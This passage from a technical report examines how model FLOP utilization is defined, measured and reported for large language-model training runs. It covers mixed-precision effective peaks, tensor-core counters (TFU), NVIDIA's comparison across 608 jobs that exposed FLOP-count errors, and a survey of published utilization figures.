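Part of the drop occurs in the multiplications themselves. Measurements by Pedersen and colleagues on a GB200 imply that, for matrices at least 4,096 wide, FP8 multiplications were about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 ones and FP4 multiplications about 3.4 times as fast. Based on the chip's peak rates, the speedups should be two and four. One reason for the shortfall is that numbers with so few bits cover a narrow range, so blocks of them share scaling factors, which the chip also has to load and apply. The measured speedups were closer to two and four for the largest matrices.

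The gap between the peaks for different number formats is also growing, because halving the bits more than doubles the peak on some newer chips. On the GB300, the FP4 peak is three times the FP8 peak. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8. A run at 2,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU would have an MFU of 50% against the BF16 peak and 11% against the FP8 peak. Outsiders who estimate a model's training compute from an assumed MFU therefore need to know which format's peak that MFU refers to.

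### An effective peak for mixed formats

Most runs described as FP8 or FP4 training use several formats. Developers commonly run the large multiplications in the lower-precision format and keep sensitive parts, such as the output projection, in BF16, so neither format's peak is the right limit for the whole run. In *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, a report from the cloud company Lambda, Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025) measure such runs in FLOP/s instead of MFU because MFU has no commonly adopted definition for them. Their improvements raised throughput from 812 trillion to 1,783 trillion FLOP/s.

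The unit of even that simpler figure is unclear. The report gives both numbers "per node", and a node in this system has eight B200 GPUs. If that unit is right, 1,783 trillion per node is 223 trillion per GPU, about 10% of the BF16 peak, although the same model reached 50% in BF16. The numbers are more plausible per GPU, which would put the improved run at 79% of the BF16 peak, or 40% of the FP8 peak.

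Pedersen and colleagues do define an MFU for mixed formats. They calculate an effective peak from the number of operations F in each format and that format's peak P:

effective peak = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

Each term in the second bracket is the shortest time the chip could take to do the operations in one format. The effective peak is therefore the total number of operations divided by the sum of these times. This is the harmonic mean of the formats' peaks, weighted by the number of operations in each.

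Suppose that each GPU has to do 1,000 trillion FLOPs, half in BF16 with a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and half in FP8 with a peak of 5,000 trillion. The BF16 half takes at least 0.2 seconds and the FP8 half at least 0.1. The chip needs at least 0.3 seconds in total, so the effective peak is 3,333 trillion FLOP/s. (The ordinary average, 3,750 trillion, would be too high because the chip spends twice as long on the slower half.) If the GPU actually achieves 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, its utilization depends on the denominator:

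| Denominator | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 2,500 | 40% |
| Effective peak | 3,333 | 30% |
| FP8 peak | 5,000 | 20% |

A small share of slow operations lowers the effective peak a lot. If a run does 90% of its operations in FP4, at a peak of 10,000 trillion operations per second, and 10% in BF16, at a peak of 2,500 trillion, the effective peak is about 7,700 trillion. With both formats running at their peaks, the BF16 operations take 31% of the time.

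Pedersen and colleagues applied the formula to about 30 days of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4, but the developers switched everything to BF16 during several debugging periods. The FLOP/s per GPU stayed roughly constant. Since BF16 has the lowest peak of the three formats, the switch lowered the effective peak and raised the MFU, even though the model was training no faster. The steady speed suggests that FP8 and FP4 were saving little time in this run, perhaps because communication or other work limited the speed.

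### Utilization above 100%

Hu instead divides by the BF16 peak whatever format the run uses. He calls the result BF16 MFU and notes that it can exceed 100%, since FP4 multiplications can run faster than the BF16 peak. The highest value in his runs was 87.7%, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GB200s.

His runs use FP4 for the matrices inside the layers and BF16 for attention and the output projection. Of the 57.9 billion FLOPs per token, 41.9 billion are in FP4 and 16.0 billion in BF16. The hardware peaks at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 2,500 trillion in BF16, so the effective peak for this mix is about 5,460 trillion, and a run at that peak would have a BF16 MFU of 218%. The table compares the two measures for four of his recipes. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are four-bit formats that differ mainly in how neighbouring values share scaling factors.

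| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | BF16 MFU | Share of effective peak (derived) | Final training loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 43.6% | 43.6% | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 27,622 | 64.0% | 29% | 1.34% higher |
| MXFP4, Hu's fastest | 37,877 | 87.7% | 40% | 6.53% higher |
| MXFP4 with extra mixing step | 37,247 | 86.3% | 39% | 2.11% higher |

BF16 MFU rises with training speed. Hu's fastest recipe has twice the BF16 MFU of the baseline and processes twice as many tokens per second. Its share of the effective peak is slightly lower than the baseline's, so on that measure the faster run looks less efficient. But BF16 MFU doesn't show how much faster the chip could run, because its upper limit depends on the mix of number formats used in training. The fastest run uses only 40% of what the chip could theoretically do with the same mix, even though its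 BF16 MFU is 87.7%.

Hu's own recipes differ from the BF16 baseline in more than format. They use larger micro-batches and recompute fewer activations, which probably accounts for some of their advantage.

Using a shorter format to speed up training can also make the model learn less well. After 160 billion tokens of training, the fastest recipe's loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, was 6.53% higher than the BF16 run's. Adding a step that spreads unusually large values across their neighbours before rounding reduced that gap to 2.11%, and the model still trained at 98% of the speed. Hu trained each recipe only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

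## How is utilization measured on running machines, and how often are reports wrong?

Engineers can measure a running job's utilization with a formula in the training code, a profiler that counts operations, or counters built into the chip.

Published MFU figures usually come from a formula in the training code, similar to those in the earlier sections. The formula doesn't slow training, but someone has to add it and update it whenever the model gets a new kind of layer. According to Pedersen and colleagues, when NVIDIA reviewed the workloads on a group of its own clusters, only about 20% reported an MFU.

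A profiler records what the chip does while a program runs. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute counts the FLOPs that each kernel executes, but this adds so much overhead that engineers use it to tune individual runs, not to monitor production (NVIDIA, 2026). Lighter profilers only record when each kernel starts and stops. In a small test on two GPUs by Ding and colleagues, this kind of tracing lengthened training steps by 0.22%. However, these GPU traces don't include FLOPs, so the numerator of the utilization ratio still has to come from a formula.

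Other tools count operations by inspecting the model instead of the chip. In an older post, Epoch AI complained that common packages could count the forward pass but not the backward pass. Enskat and Wiesner still had to work around the same limitation in 2026, by multiplying their tool's forward-pass count by three.

Counters on the chip run all the time, and monitoring software can read them every few seconds for any job in any framework, without changes to the training code. Reading them on NVIDIA's GPUs requires administrator rights, so a customer who rents GPUs may have to rely on the cloud provider for the figures.

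| Method | What it needs | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the training code | Model dimensions, step time, a correct formula | Operations the model requires | Jobs without a formula; its own errors |
| Profiler | Access to the job, time to run it slowly | Operations each kernel executes | Most of the run |
| Chip counters | Administrator rights, the correct maximum clock | Time the matrix circuits are active | Why they are idle; whether the work was necessary |

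### From active cycles to TFU

Pedersen and colleagues used two of these counters to estimate MFU. They called the estimate overall FLOP utilization (OFU) in May 2026, and NVIDIA renamed it tensor FLOP utilization (TFU) that December.

The first counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active. A tensor core does a fixed number of FLOPs in each active cycle, so this share is roughly the FLOPs per cycle that the chip achieves, divided by the most it could achieve. But MFU compares rates per second, and a chip running below its maximum clock speed gets through fewer cycles per second. The second counter gives the clock speed, which corrects for this:

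TFU = (active cycles ÷ all cycles) × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles while the clock averages 1,352 MHz, as it did in the matrix test described earlier. That is 74% of the tensor cores' maximum clock of 1,830 MHz, so TFU is 0.5 × 0.74, or 37%.

An example in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its monitoring software, shows why clock speed matters. A test program runs matrix multiplications on an A100 at about 253 trillion FLOP/s, 81% of the chip's peak, but the tensor cores are reported as active in 93% of cycles. The two figures would agree if the clock had averaged about 1,230 MHz instead of its maximum of 1,410 MHz.

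The formula doesn't include a FLOP count or a number format. A tensor core does twice as many FLOPs per cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but the peak is also twice as high, so an active cycle counts the same in either format. In a job that mixes formats, TFU therefore estimates utilization against the effective peak. In the earlier example of a GPU that splits its work between BF16 and FP8, the operations it does each second would take 0.3 seconds at peak speed, so its tensor cores would be active 30% of the time. This matches the utilization calculated from the effective peak.

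TFU doesn't show where the lost time went. According to the manual, 20% activity could mean that a fifth of the chip's processors are working constantly, or that all of them are working a fifth of the time. An engineer needs a profiler to find the responsible kernel, and the monitoring software has to stop reading the counters while the profiler uses them.

### Where TFU and MFU differ

Padding raises TFU above MFU because a tensor core is just as active when it multiplies the zeros in an incomplete tile as when it does useful work. Pedersen and colleagues timed 3,500 matrix multiplications of random shapes, 500 for each combination of chip and number format. They ran each for five minutes and compared TFU with the utilization calculated from the matrices' true dimensions. With 16-bit numbers, TFU was off by an average of 1.9 percentage points on the H100 and 1.1 on the GB200. They then counted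 the padded operations with a profiler and corrected for them. This reduced the H100's error to 0.06 points but hardly changed the size of the GB200's, because it turned a small overestimate into a small underestimate. Since the correction requires a profiler, it isn't much use for monitoring a whole fleet.

Clock readings add some noise because the chip reports its clock speed only at the moment of each reading, while it averages tensor-core activity over the whole interval between readings. Pedersen and colleagues used the 50-minute GB200 test mentioned earlier to check how much accuracy they would lose by taking a reading every 5 to 30 seconds instead of every second. Even at 30 seconds, the average TFU was uncertain by only 0.22 percentage points. Short measurements are noisier, and intervals above 30 seconds miss some activity because the counter can't average over more than 30 seconds.

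Using the wrong maximum clock speed can cause a larger error. NVIDIA has not published a separate maximum clock speed for the GB200's tensor cores, so Pedersen and colleagues use the chip's general maximum, which reproduces the published peak.

Recomputation causes a much larger difference than padding or clock noise. TFU includes recomputed work because the tensor cores are active during it, so TFU is closer to HFU than to MFU, even though NVIDIA calls it a proxy for MFU. If a job recomputes its whole forward pass, a TFU of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30% at most. TFU would have been nearly useless for choosing between the two versions of the 530-billion-parameter model that Korthikanti and colleagues timed in 2022, because one version was 30% faster but both had almost the same HFU.

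### The 608-job comparison

Pedersen and colleagues compared TFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs that one NVIDIA research group ran on H100s between 27 August and 10 September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and used 8 to 5,888 GPUs each. All ran on NVIDIA's training framework Megatron-LM, which calculated the MFU.

The mean MFU was 25.1% and the mean TFU was 25.0%, but the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points for individual jobs, and by more than 10 points for about a fifth of them. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two measures always rise and fall together.

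The researchers traced the largest differences to two errors in Megatron-LM's FLOP counts, which affected 82 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation rises to 0.78. So at least 13% of the MFU reports in this sample were wrong, and the errors inflated MFU. The sample covers one group, one framework and two weeks, and many of the affected jobs trained similar models, so the 13% may not hold elsewhere. Developers probably check the MFU of a flagship model more carefully than that of a routine experiment.

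Even without the 82 jobs, 16.7% of the rest, or about 88 jobs, still differed by more than 10 points. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that significant differences consistently came from faulty FLOP counts and not from TFU, but they traced only some of the differences to a cause. A selection of their results by job size shows how uneven the agreement was:

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean reported MFU | Mean difference from TFU (percentage points) |
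|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

The paper says that agreement improves with scale, and all the groups with 768 or more GPUs stayed below five points. But the 64-GPU jobs also agreed well, so the model being trained may matter more than the number of GPUs. The 608 jobs used only 80 configurations, and some groups seem to consist of nearly identical runs. In the 5,888-GPU group, for example, the standard deviation of MFU was 0.1 points.

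The second comparison used the 30-day run on 6,144 GB200s from the previous section. The correlation between TFU and MFU was 0.72 for individual readings and 0.98 when the researchers averaged the readings for each of the run's 174 jobs. TFU and MFU also differed by less than one percentage point on average. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that the MFU was right, because all the jobs trained the same model, and a formula that doubled every MFU would have given the same 0.98.

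### Two wrong counts and a disputed one

A job training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its TFU was 25.58%. Megatron-LM had overcounted the model's FLOPs. To reduce computation, the model shrank each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but Megatron-LM calculated the experts' FLOPs using all 2,048. This made the count four times too high for the experts and about three times too high for the whole model. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, below the average for the 608 jobs.

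TFU was still seven points higher than the corrected MFU, and Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the rest of the difference. Recomputing the whole forward pass and padding the matrices by about 4% would together produce almost exactly this gap, but other causes are possible.

The other error affected hybrid models, which combine several kinds of layer. One 8-billion-parameter model mixed attention, Mamba, ordinary feed-forward and mixture-of-experts layers. The FLOP counter in the version of Megatron-LM that the group used didn't support such models and treated every layer as attention plus an ordinary feed-forward part. It gave an MFU of 24.51%, compared with a TFU of 15.56%. After programmers gave each kind of layer its own formula, runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had reported MFUs of 17.8 to 18.0%, within one percentage point of their TFU.

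Comparing MFU with tensor core activity can catch errors of this size. CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance* (2026) points out that MFU can't exceed the share of time the tensor cores are active. The 288-GPU job could pass this test only if its GPUs had averaged less than half their maximum clock speed. The limit applies only if the MFU calculation uses the peak throughput of the job's training format and leaves out masked attention scores.

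Outsiders usually have no counter readings to compare with a published MFU. They can at least repeat the calculation if the developer states its formula, as Reflection does in the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a third case as a miscount, though the original MFU seems to have been right. An 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos was training on 256 GB200s, with a reported MFU of 26% and a TFU of 34%. The researchers found that the run recomputed its forward pass and that the framework's formula omitted this work. Including it raised the figure they call MFU to 33%.

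But MFU excludes recomputation, as does the MFU formula in NVIDIA's own December 2026 post, so the 26% was the run's MFU and the 33% was its HFU. Using the 33% to estimate how many FLOPs the model required would give a figure 27% too high. The case does support TFU as a measurement of what the chips execute, since TFU came within a percentage point of the HFU.

### A forgotten debugging setting

Counters are most useful for jobs that have no FLOP formula. One NVIDIA lab trains models for robots and often tries new designs, so its researchers rarely work out the FLOPs per token. The lab added TFU to the dashboard for every job, and a run on 256 H100s showed a lower TFU than the team expected.

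The team recorded a profiler trace and found that someone had left a debugging setting on in the lab's shared code. The setting made PyTorch, the framework that ran the job, send extra messages to check every exchange of data between GPUs. These messages went through the servers' CPUs, which are much slower at this, and the GPUs had to wait. The trace contained 15,360 sends and 7,560 receives from these checks.

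When the team switched the setting off, TFU rose 2.5 times. Pedersen and colleagues give this ratio but not the percentages before and after. Because the checks used no tensor cores, the matrix work per step should have stayed the same, so each step probably took about 40% as long as before. An MFU formula would also have revealed the slowdown, but nobody had written one for this model.

According to CoreWeave, if the displayed GPU utilization is high but the tensor cores are mostly idle, the problem is probably in the job's software. CoreWeave also says that a sudden drop in MFU on only certain servers suggests faulty hardware.

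### Independent tests and other chips

The evidence for TFU comes from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, the counters and the monitoring software. Four of the five people who wrote the paper also wrote the December post that recommends the measure to customers. The results include errors in NVIDIA's own framework and low utilization on its clusters, so they aren't especially flattering to the company. But no outside group appears to have published a comparison of TFU with MFU.

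An operator could calculate an equivalent of TFU on AMD's GPUs, because AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes the percentage utilization of the matrix units and the current and maximum clock speeds. AMD turns the matrix-unit metric off by default because the hardware can run only one profiler at a time. According to AMD's profiling manual, some of the company's data-centre chips lack FLOP counters (AMD).

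For TPUs, Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library* reports "TensorCore utilization", but it observes the chip for only 10 microseconds in every second. A single reading is therefore little evidence of overall utilization, though an average over many chips and hours could be accurate. The name is also misleading for anyone used to NVIDIA's terms, because a TPU's TensorCore is its main processor, which includes a matrix unit alongside other circuits. A newer tool, described in Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026), converts the chip's raw counters into separate utilization percentages for its parts. In Google's example, the connection that feeds data to the matrix unit has an average utilization of 7.3%. Neither document compares its percentages with MFU.

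Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tries to separate HFU from MFU on its Trainium chips. Its profiler estimates HFU from all the instructions the matrix engine executes, and MFU from only the matrix multiplications in the model's definition (AWS). The difference shows how much of the engine's work went into things like padding and rearranging matrices.

Operators can also check reported MFU against power consumption, which doesn't depend on the matrix-unit counters. In single-GPU tests at the Technical University of Berlin, Enskat and Wiesner found that power rose almost linearly with MFU for a given number format and batch size. After fitting a line for each combination, they could predict power from MFU with an average error of about 1%. If a job's reported MFU doubled after a software update while its power stayed the same, an operator would have good reason to suspect the formula. But recomputed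 work also uses power, so power readings can't show whether a figure is MFU or HFU.

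## What utilization have large training runs reported?

Developers have reported MFUs from just under 20% to a little over 55% for the main stage of training a language model. Most figures from 2026 are between 18% and 33%, lower than those of the previous few years.

### The figures up to 2024

Google's 2022 note gives the MFU of four of the largest models of their time: 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 32% for DeepMind's Gopher (2021), 30% for NVIDIA and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing NLG (2022), and 46% for PaLM. The PaLM team calculated all four figures, so the first three are estimates of other teams' runs.

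According to the note, PaLM's figure isn't directly comparable with the rest. PaLM's layers run attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, which suits the hardware better than running them one after the other. This design probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Google's benchmarks of standard models reached 44 to 56% on 64 to 2,048 chips of the same kind.

Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, reached 30% utilization on 2,240 A100s. Korthikanti and colleagues timed a model of the same size on the same number of A100s and got 42.1 to 54.2%, depending on recomputation. Since the hardware was the same, newer software and a short, undisturbed test must account for most of the difference.

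In 2024 ByteDance reported 55.2% utilization for its training system MegaScale, in a test with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B in production. Both models were dense, meaning every token uses all the parameters.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Many of the largest models since then have been mixture-of-experts (sparse) models. Huawei published utilization figures for a dense model and a sparse one, a month apart. The dense *Pangu Ultra* (2025), with 135 billion parameters, exceeded 52% utilization on 8,192 of the company's Ascend chips. The sparse *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), with 718 billion parameters, reached 30.0% on about 6,000.

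Other sparse models reached higher utilization. Baidu reported an MFU of up to 47% for its ERNIE 4.5 series, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that has slower links between chips and complies with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an MFU of 43.7% if the FLOPs count includes the masked half of attention and 38.9% if it doesn't.

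Reflection reported much lower utilization for Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pretraining, the main stage, when the run was going steadily, and 18% over all executed steps. In midtraining, a later stage on more specialized data, the median was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with sequences of 512,000.

Smaller projects reported similar percentages in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss public project, reports 27 to 30% for its 8-billion-parameter model and 20 to 33% for its 70-billion-parameter model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% over 23 days on up to 512 A100s, and a peak of 31%. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes further training of small existing models on Turkish legal text, reports a median of 18.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. But small clusters can also be very efficient, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered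 training data that reports 56% on 128 H100s.

The table lists these runs alongside several benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports FLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on newer software, and the percentages marked "derived" are those figures divided by the BF16 peak. Peaks are in trillion FLOP/s, and a dash marks a detail that was not given with the figure.

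| Year | Model | Chips | Number format | Peak used | FLOPs counted | Averaged over | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Production runs* | | | | | | | |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175B | V100 | – | – | No recomputation | – | 21% |
| 2021 | Gopher, 280B | 4,096 TPU v3 | – | – | No recomputation | – | 32% |
| 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530B | 2,240 A100 | – | – | No recomputation | – | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | – | – | No recomputation | – | 46% |
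| 2024 | Llama 3, 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100 | BF16 | 989 | – | – | 38–43% |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra, 135B | 8,192 Ascend | – | – | – | – | Over 52% |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | About 6,000 Ascend | – | – | – | – | 30.0% |
| 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 | – | FP8, mixed | – | – | Best value | Up to 47% |
| 2025 | Deep Ignorance | 128 H100 | – | 989 | – | Mean of several runs | 56% |
| 2026 | Mecellem, 4B | H100 | – | 989 | – | Median | 18.7% |
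| 2026 | EngGPT2, pretraining | Up to 512 A100 | – | 312 | – | Whole stage | 21% |
| 2026 | EngGPT2, long sequences | Up to 512 A100 | – | 312 | – | Whole stage | 14% |
| 2026 | Apertus 1.5, 8B | GH200 | – | 989 | Includes attention | Longest segment of each phase | 27–30% |
| 2026 | Apertus 1.5, 70B | GH200 | – | 989 | Includes attention | Longest segment of each phase | 20–33% |
| 2026 | Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 6 per active parameter | Steady running | 21% |
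| 2026 | Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 6 per active parameter | All executed steps | 18% |
| 2026 | Beam, 32,000 tokens | GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 6 per active parameter | Median | 13.7% |
| 2026 | Beam, 512,000 tokens | GB300 | BF16 | 2,250 | 6 per active parameter | Median | 7.7% |
| *Benchmarks and tests* | | | | | | | |
| 2021 | Megatron, 1.7B–1T | 32–3,072 A100 | – | – | Recomputation removed (× 0.75) | – | 32–39% |
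| 2022 | Standard models, 18B–1T | 64–2,048 TPU v4 | – | – | No recomputation | – | 44–56% |
| 2022 | Korthikanti and colleagues, 530B | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 312 | Attention in full | – | 54.2% |
| 2024 | MegaScale, 175B | 12,288 GPUs | – | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | FP8, mixed | 989 (BF16) | Attention in full / half | Test of two networks | 43.7% / 38.9% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core | H100 | FP8 | 989 (BF16) | – | – | 37% (derived) |
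| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core | GB200 | – | 2,500 (BF16) | – | – | 42% (derived) |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core | GB300 | – | 2,500 (BF16) | – | – | 49% (derived) |
| 2026 | Hu, Llama 8B | GB200 | BF16 | 2,500 | Attention in full | – | 43.6% |

### Averages over different stretches of a run

A developer can average MFU over the best few hours of a run or over months, and few say which they chose. Reflection reports two pretraining figures for Beam: 21% excluding the slow period after each restart, and 18% including it. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the median time to get back to 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes.

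The Apertus figures are means over the longest segment of each training phase. The first phase of the 70-billion-parameter model used 512 nodes of the Alps supercomputer, with four GPUs per node. In its longest segment, it processed 713 tokens per second per GPU, or 33% MFU. At that speed, 2,048 GPUs would need 76 hours to process the phase's 0.40 trillion tokens, but the phase's 21 segments took 158 hours. For the second phase, which ran at 562 tokens per second per GPU and 26% MFU in its longest segment, the same calculation gives 292 hours, but the 65 segments took 463 hours. Some segments may have used fewer nodes. If all segments used 512 nodes, the average MFU was about 16% in both phases.

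EngGPT2's 21%, by contrast, is an average over all of pretraining. Its peak of 31% is more comparable to Apertus's 33% or Beam's 21%. Baidu's "up to 47%" is a maximum, so readers can't tell from it how much lower utilization was during the rest of training.

### Tokens per second as a check

The number of tokens each chip processes per second can be measured without a FLOP count or the chip's peak FLOP rate. Readers can therefore use it to check a reported MFU, or use it instead of MFU for runs of the same model.

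DeepSeek's 43.7% MFU comes from a test that compared two ways of wiring the cluster, but it probably holds for the actual training of V3 too, because training ran at almost the same speed. The test processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 1,542 per second on each GPU. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second on each GPU.

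The same kind of check roughly confirms Beam's 18%. Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, and 77% of that time went into steps the company kept. That gives about 2,660 tokens per second per GPU during those steps and an MFU of 17%.

Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE are also consistent with each other. Its engineers raised MFU from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000, while throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second. MFU and throughput per chip both rose by a factor of 1.6.

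Models differ in how much arithmetic they need per token, so the next table multiplies each run's token rate by six FLOPs per active parameter, which leaves out attention. The token rates for Llama 3 and Beam are calculated from their reported MFUs, assuming that Meta counted attention in full. The others come from reported speeds. Pangu Ultra MoE's published dimensions imply about 39 billion active parameters.

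| Run | Active parameters | Tokens per second per chip | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, H100 | 405 billion | 154 | 374 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 37 billion | 1,542 | 342 | 35% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, first phase, GH200 | 70 billion | 713 | 299 | 30% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, second phase, GH200 | 70 billion | 562 | 236 | 24% |
| Beam, steady, GB300 | 23.4 billion | 3,365 | 473 | 21% |
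| Pangu Ultra MoE, Ascend | 39 billion | 243 | 57 | – |

Counting FLOPs the same way narrows the utilization gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Beam from 23 percentage points to 14. Beam still has the lowest utilization in the table, but each of its GPUs does the most model arithmetic per second, 26% more than an H100 did for Llama 3. Its utilization is low because the GB300's peak throughput is more than twice the H100's.

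The Pangu row shows that MFU can be a poor guide to relative speed. Each of DeepSeek's GPUs processes more than six times as many tokens per second as each of Huawei's Ascend chips, for models with almost the same number of active parameters, but the reported MFUs differ by a factor of less than 1.5. The Ascend chip's lower peak probably accounts for most of the remaining difference in speed, and differences in counting may account for some.

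### Why the recent figures are lower

Number formats explain very little of the drop. Reflection trained Beam in BF16 and calculated its MFU against a BF16 peak, and the Apertus, EngGPT2 and Mecellem figures also use 16-bit peaks. Using a lower-precision peak would mainly reduce the higher MFU figures. Baidu's Hugging Face page for the model, *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, describes FP8 mixed-precision training. DeepSeek also trained V3 largely in FP8 but used the BF16 peak. Against the FP8 peak, V3's MFU would be 19 to 22%, about the same as Beam's.

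This problem will grow as more developers train in four-bit formats. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion active parameters, in NVFP4. But it kept the last 16 layers, the attention projections and several other parts in higher precision, so a fair MFU would need an effective peak throughput that reflects the mix of precisions.

Sparsity matters more. Huawei's two models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share a chip family and much of the software. The sparse model has little more than half the MFU of the dense one. Sending tokens to their experts takes time, and chips with less popular experts sit idle while those with popular ones finish. The inactive parameters also take up memory. For the smaller *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei spread the experts over fewer chips and could drop the recomputation and memory swapping that the larger model needed.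 These changes, together with improvements carried over from the larger model, raised MFU by 35% relative to the starting point.

But engineering can reduce the penalty for sparsity. It raised Pangu Ultra MoE's utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%, almost as large a factor as the one that separates it from the dense model. DeepSeek-V3 comes within three percentage points of Llama 3 on the common count, although FP8 helped and it ran on an eighth as many GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that communication within a mixture-of-experts layer takes less time than computation, so software can hide nearly all of it behind the computation.

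NVIDIA's benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 give less reason to blame faster chips for low utilization than Beam's percentage does. Throughput rose from 368 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 to 1,048 trillion on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300. These are 2.8 and 3.4 times the H100's throughput, while the newer chips' BF16 peak is 2.5 times the H100's, so utilization rose. NVIDIA's newer systems also connect 72 GPUs with fast links, which particularly helps sparse models.

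In these benchmarks, NVIDIA forced the model to distribute tokens evenly among its experts, an advantage that real training lacks. The benchmark's 49% is measured against a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOPs per second, and Beam's 21% would be 19% against the same peak. FP8 could explain part of the gap between 19% and 49% if NVIDIA used it on the GB300 as it did on the H100. Attention, which Reflection doesn't count, could also explain part of it. The published figures include no test that separates these causes.

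Power limits slow chips even in simple matrix tests, and some systems have stricter limits than others. The Apertus team notes that its GH200 modules are capped at 660 watts and cannot reach the 989 trillion FLOP/s used as the denominator in calculating utilization. DeepSeek also names power as a key limit when software keeps the arithmetic circuits, memory and network busy at once.

Long sequences explain the lowest rows, but not the 21% reported for the main stages of both Beam and EngGPT2. EngGPT2's utilization fell from 21% to 14% when its developers moved to longer sequences, and they attribute the drop to both the sequences and less efficient parallelism. Reflection's formula omits attention, which could explain some of Beam's drop to 7.7%. It could explain the whole drop only if the model did nearly 90 times as much attention work per token as in pretraining. That is possible with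 sequences of 512,000 tokens if most of the documents are very long, but Reflection doesn't give their lengths.

Counting attention FLOPs can make a run with long sequences look very efficient. NVIDIA's benchmark of the sparse model Qwen3-235B, with sequences of 131,072 tokens, sustained 1,150 trillion FLOP/s per GB300, or 46% of the BF16 peak. Based on Qwen3's published dimensions, attention accounts for 80 to 90% of those FLOPs, depending on whether NVIDIA counted the masked half of the attention matrix. Reflection's formula would give an MFU below 10% for the same run.

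These causes don't explain the low MFU of the Mecellem models, which are small, dense and trained on H100s. That result, along with EngGPT2's low MFU on five-year-old A100s, suggests that part of the apparent decline comes from a change in who reports MFU. The earlier rows come mostly from large companies with specialist teams, while several of the 2026 rows come from smaller groups that published ordinary averages.

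### Which figures get published

The table probably overstates what large runs typically achieve, because developers usually mention MFU when they are pleased with it and have little reason to report low utilization. Huawei, for example, presents both of its figures as the result of successful optimization. Its dense model improved from a baseline of 43% to 52%, which is a gain of nine percentage points, or 21% in relative terms, though Huawei calls it a 9% relative improvement.

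Benchmarks are even more likely to produce high figures, because they often last only minutes and engineers can choose the model size, batch size and number of chips. But benchmark figures aren't always higher than production figures. NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 reached 368 trillion FLOP/s even though it distributed tokens evenly, which is less than the 385 or 432 trillion that DeepSeek measured on its H800s.

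By contrast, Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 jobs at NVIDIA that nobody had selected for efficiency. The jobs averaged an MFU of 25%, even though faulty FLOP counts inflated the figure for some of them. Many were probably experiments that their owners had no reason to tune, so a company's largest run should exceed that average.

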